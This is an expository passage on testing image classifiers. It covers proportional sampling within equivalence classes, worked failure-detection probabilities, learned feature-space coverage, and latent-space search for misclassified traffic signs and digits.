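Dividing the inputs into classes can help even when no class is homogeneous, provided the tester draws tests at random within each class and in proportion to its size. Chen and Yu showed in 1994 that this method, proportional sampling, is at least as likely to find a failure as the same number of random tests from the whole range, wherever the failures lie.

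The proof takes a few lines. Let class i have failure rate θᵢ and receive nᵢ of the n tests. Since the draws are independent, the chance that all n tests miss is

(1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

This is a product of n numbers, in which 1 − θᵢ appears nᵢ times. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a product of n non-negative numbers is at most the n-th power of their average. Their average is the sum of (nᵢ/n)(1 − θᵢ) over all classes. Under proportional sampling, nᵢ/n is the share of all inputs that belong to class i, so the average is the share of all inputs that pass, 1 − θ. The chance of missing is therefore at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is the chance that n random tests all miss. The two are equal only if every class has the same failure rate.

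With four classes of equal size and one test in each, the chances of finding a failure are:

| Overall failure rate | Location of the failures | One test per class | Four random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | All in one class | 16% | 15.07% |
| 4% | Half in each of two classes | 15.36% | 15.07% |
| 4% | Spread evenly | 15.07% | 15.07% |
| 25% | Filling one class completely | 100% | 68.4% |
| 25% | Spread evenly | 68.4% | 68.4% |

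Both methods find an average of 0.16 failures per set of four tests at a failure rate of 4%. Random testing sometimes finds two or more failures in the same set, so more of its sets contain none. In the first row, only one of the class-based tests can fail, so no set contains more than one failure.

The gain is large only when a class consists mostly of failures, as in the fourth row. Scattered failures are unlikely to make up most of a range of angles. According to Chen and colleagues, early experiments on ordinary programs also found only a slight advantage for class-based testing, and Weyuker and Jeng's analysis traced its strength to the grouping of failing inputs. Dividing classifier tests by picture may therefore be more useful than dividing them by angle, because some pictures are misclassified far more often than others.

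Proportional sampling also preserves the confidence claim from random testing, so 299 passes still support an overall failure rate below 1%.

### Equal numbers of tests in unequal classes

One test per class is proportional only if the classes have equal sizes. Suppose a tester divides a 60-degree range into "leaning left" (25 degrees wide), "nearly upright" (10 degrees) and "leaning right" (25 degrees), and has 12 tests to spend. The classifier fails at 6 degrees' worth of angles, or 10% of the range. The table compares two possible locations for these failures:

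| Tests for left, upright and right | 3 failing degrees in each leaning class | 6 failing degrees in the upright class |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | 64.0% | 97.4% |
| 5, 2 and 5 (proportional) | 72.1% | 84.0% |
| 12 random tests from the whole range | 71.8% | 71.8% |

Equal numbers of tests per class do best if the failures are in the upright class and worst if they aren't. Chen and colleagues report a proof that proportional allocation is the only one that never does worse than random testing, whatever the program, but they don't claim that it is always the best choice. A tester who knows where failures occur, or where they do the most harm, can reasonably depart from it, as Salay and Czarnecki's emphasis on high-risk inputs would require.

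Proportional allocation often doesn't give whole numbers of tests. For these cases, Chen and colleagues describe a simple procedure that gives every class one test, then assigns each further test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. In the example, the three classes get 3, 2 and 3 of the first eight tests, and after twelve tests the allocation is exactly proportional.

### One random angle in every small class

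The guarantee depends on random draws within each class, so a tester who always takes the midpoint loses it. This matters when the classes are narrow and the tests form a regular grid. Suppose 2 degrees of a 60-degree range fail, and the tester runs 30 tests. These are the chances of finding a failure with three methods:

| Failing angles | Regular 2-degree grid | One random angle in each 2-degree class | 30 random angles |
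|---|---|---|---|
| One band of 2 degrees | 100% | 75% to 100% | 64% |
| Twenty bands of 0.1 degrees, 2 degrees apart | 5% | 64% | 64% |

Random angles in small classes do reasonably well in both cases, and they cost no more than the grid. (The 75% applies when the wide band lies half in one class and half in the next.)

Chen and colleagues report that this version, with equal classes and one random test in each, improved on random testing by an average of about 7.5% on published programs with deliberately inserted errors. The largest gain was 27%, and the smallest was statistically insignificant.

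### Classes that hold for certain and classes that people can read

The classes in earlier sections differ greatly in how well they justify the step from one test to many inputs:

| Kind of class | Example | Do all members get the same label? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles that produce identical images | Up to 95,496 ranges for one 224-pixel photograph, within 2 degrees | Yes, because the classifier receives the same picture | Very large numbers, and only with nearest-pixel interpolation |
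| Certified cells | 60 cells of 1 degree for one MNIST digit, within 30 degrees | Yes, by proof | The verifier can't decide many cells, especially for larger pictures |
| Ranges that people choose | "Rotation from 0 to 5 degrees, in daylight" | Not shown | A pass says little about the rest of the range |
| Cells of a learned feature space | 100 cells for all handwritten digits | Not shown | As above, and people may struggle to interpret the cells |

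Identical images and certified cells both apply to one picture at a time, and a certified cell doesn't need a test. The other two kinds can cover a collection of pictures with a few hundred classes, which makes them practical for a test plan.

Classes don't have to consist of neighbouring values. For a network like ResNet50, which has a subsampling factor of 32, shifts 32 pixels apart form a class that is closer to homogeneous than "0 to 5 pixels". Few people would think of that class when reading the requirement.

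### Dividing up a learned feature space

Ranges of angle, shift and brightness capture only the changes that someone thought to list. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl instead use a second network, an encoder, to find the features. It compresses each picture into d numbers and is trained so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The method divides each number's range into k intervals, each containing an equal share of the training pictures. This gives k^d cells, and the share of cells that contain at least one test picture is the test set's "manifold combination coverage".

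Two features with ten intervals each give 100 cells. If 500 test digits land in 83 of them, coverage is 83%, and adding near-copies of those digits won't raise it.

Byun and colleagues contrast coverage of the input space with neuron coverage, which counts how many units inside the network the tests activate. Neuron coverage depends on the network's design. If its units can output only positive numbers and the tester sets the threshold at zero, a single picture activates nearly all of them. Sun, Huang and colleagues similarly point out in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that a few training pictures can bring neuron coverage to 100%. Coverage of the input space doesn't change when developers retrain or replace the network, so they can keep the same target throughout a project.

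Byun and colleagues tested nine models for digits, small photographs and driving, and found that their measure produced more balanced test sets than the measures based on network structure, with little loss in the ability to reveal failures. The results varied strongly with the dataset, the network and the settings.

The measure ignores near-copies, which is a drawback when failures are scattered. A picture and the same picture rotated by 2 degrees often fall into the same cell, and testing both then scores no higher than testing one, even though one may pass and the other fail. Byun and colleagues designed the measure to check whether a test set represents the expected inputs, and they treat sensitivity to tiny adversarial changes as a separate question. Rotations and shifts fall somewhere between expected inputs and adversarial changes.

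### How often a learned cell contains a failure

Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), provide evidence on whether small regions of a learned space are homogeneous. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, on 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs. The autoencoder describes each picture with 16 numbers and a label for the type of sign. From any 16 numbers and a sign type, it can generate a new test picture with a known correct label.

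They drew random points in this space and checked the classifier on the resulting pictures. They then started from random points and used gradient search to look for a failure nearby, changing each of the 16 numbers by at most 0.5. The random draws ranged from −1 to 1 in each number, so the search region was about half as wide as the whole range. The table shows the share of test pictures that the classifiers got wrong:

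| Classifier | Random point | Worst point found within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer network | 1.7% | 44.2% |

For the first traffic-sign network, at least 68% of the random points (75.9% minus 7.8%) were classified correctly but had a failure within the search limit. Regions of this size therefore usually contain both correct and incorrect classifications, so one passing test is weak evidence about the rest of its region. With a limit of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the search still found failures from 49% of the starting points. The true shares of regions with failures may be higher, since the search can miss some.

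The autoencoder may cause some of the failures. If it draws a sign so badly that a person couldn't read it, a wrong label isn't a defect in the classifier. Speth and colleagues note that points far from the centre can decode into unrealistic pictures. They didn't test a classifier on CIFAR-100 because the reconstructions were too blurred.

Gradient search works much better here than it did on rotations and shifts, perhaps because it has 16 numbers to adjust instead of three.

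Smaller cells would be more homogeneous, but their number grows quickly. Cutting each of the 16 numbers into two intervals gives 65,536 cells, and the 39,209 training pictures could occupy at most 60% of them. Cutting each into three gives 43 million cells.

### What a coverage of 100% means

Unproven classes are still useful as a record of which conditions have been tested, so that a reviewer can notice that a test set contains no tilted signs at night. They can also reveal conditions under which a classifier does badly. In the search by Speth and colleagues, the first traffic-sign network failed on 99.9% of the test pictures for "bicycles crossing" but only 2.6% for "no entry". Failures tended to be more common for sign types with few training pictures, which suggests where to collect more data. The 2026 testing tool by Arif and colleagues, with its 216 combinations of changes, has a similar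 use.

A coverage of 100% means that every equivalence class contains at least one test. A test set can reach 100% even if the classifier gets every test wrong, so developers need to report the results for each class alongside the coverage.

One passing test per class gives much stronger evidence about the whole range than about any single class. Suppose a tester divides the inputs into 216 equally large classes, draws one random test from each, and every test passes. By the rule for proportional sampling, the overall failure rate is below 1.4% at 95% confidence. For any one class, the same confidence level shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passes in a class, or 12,744 tests across all 216 classes.
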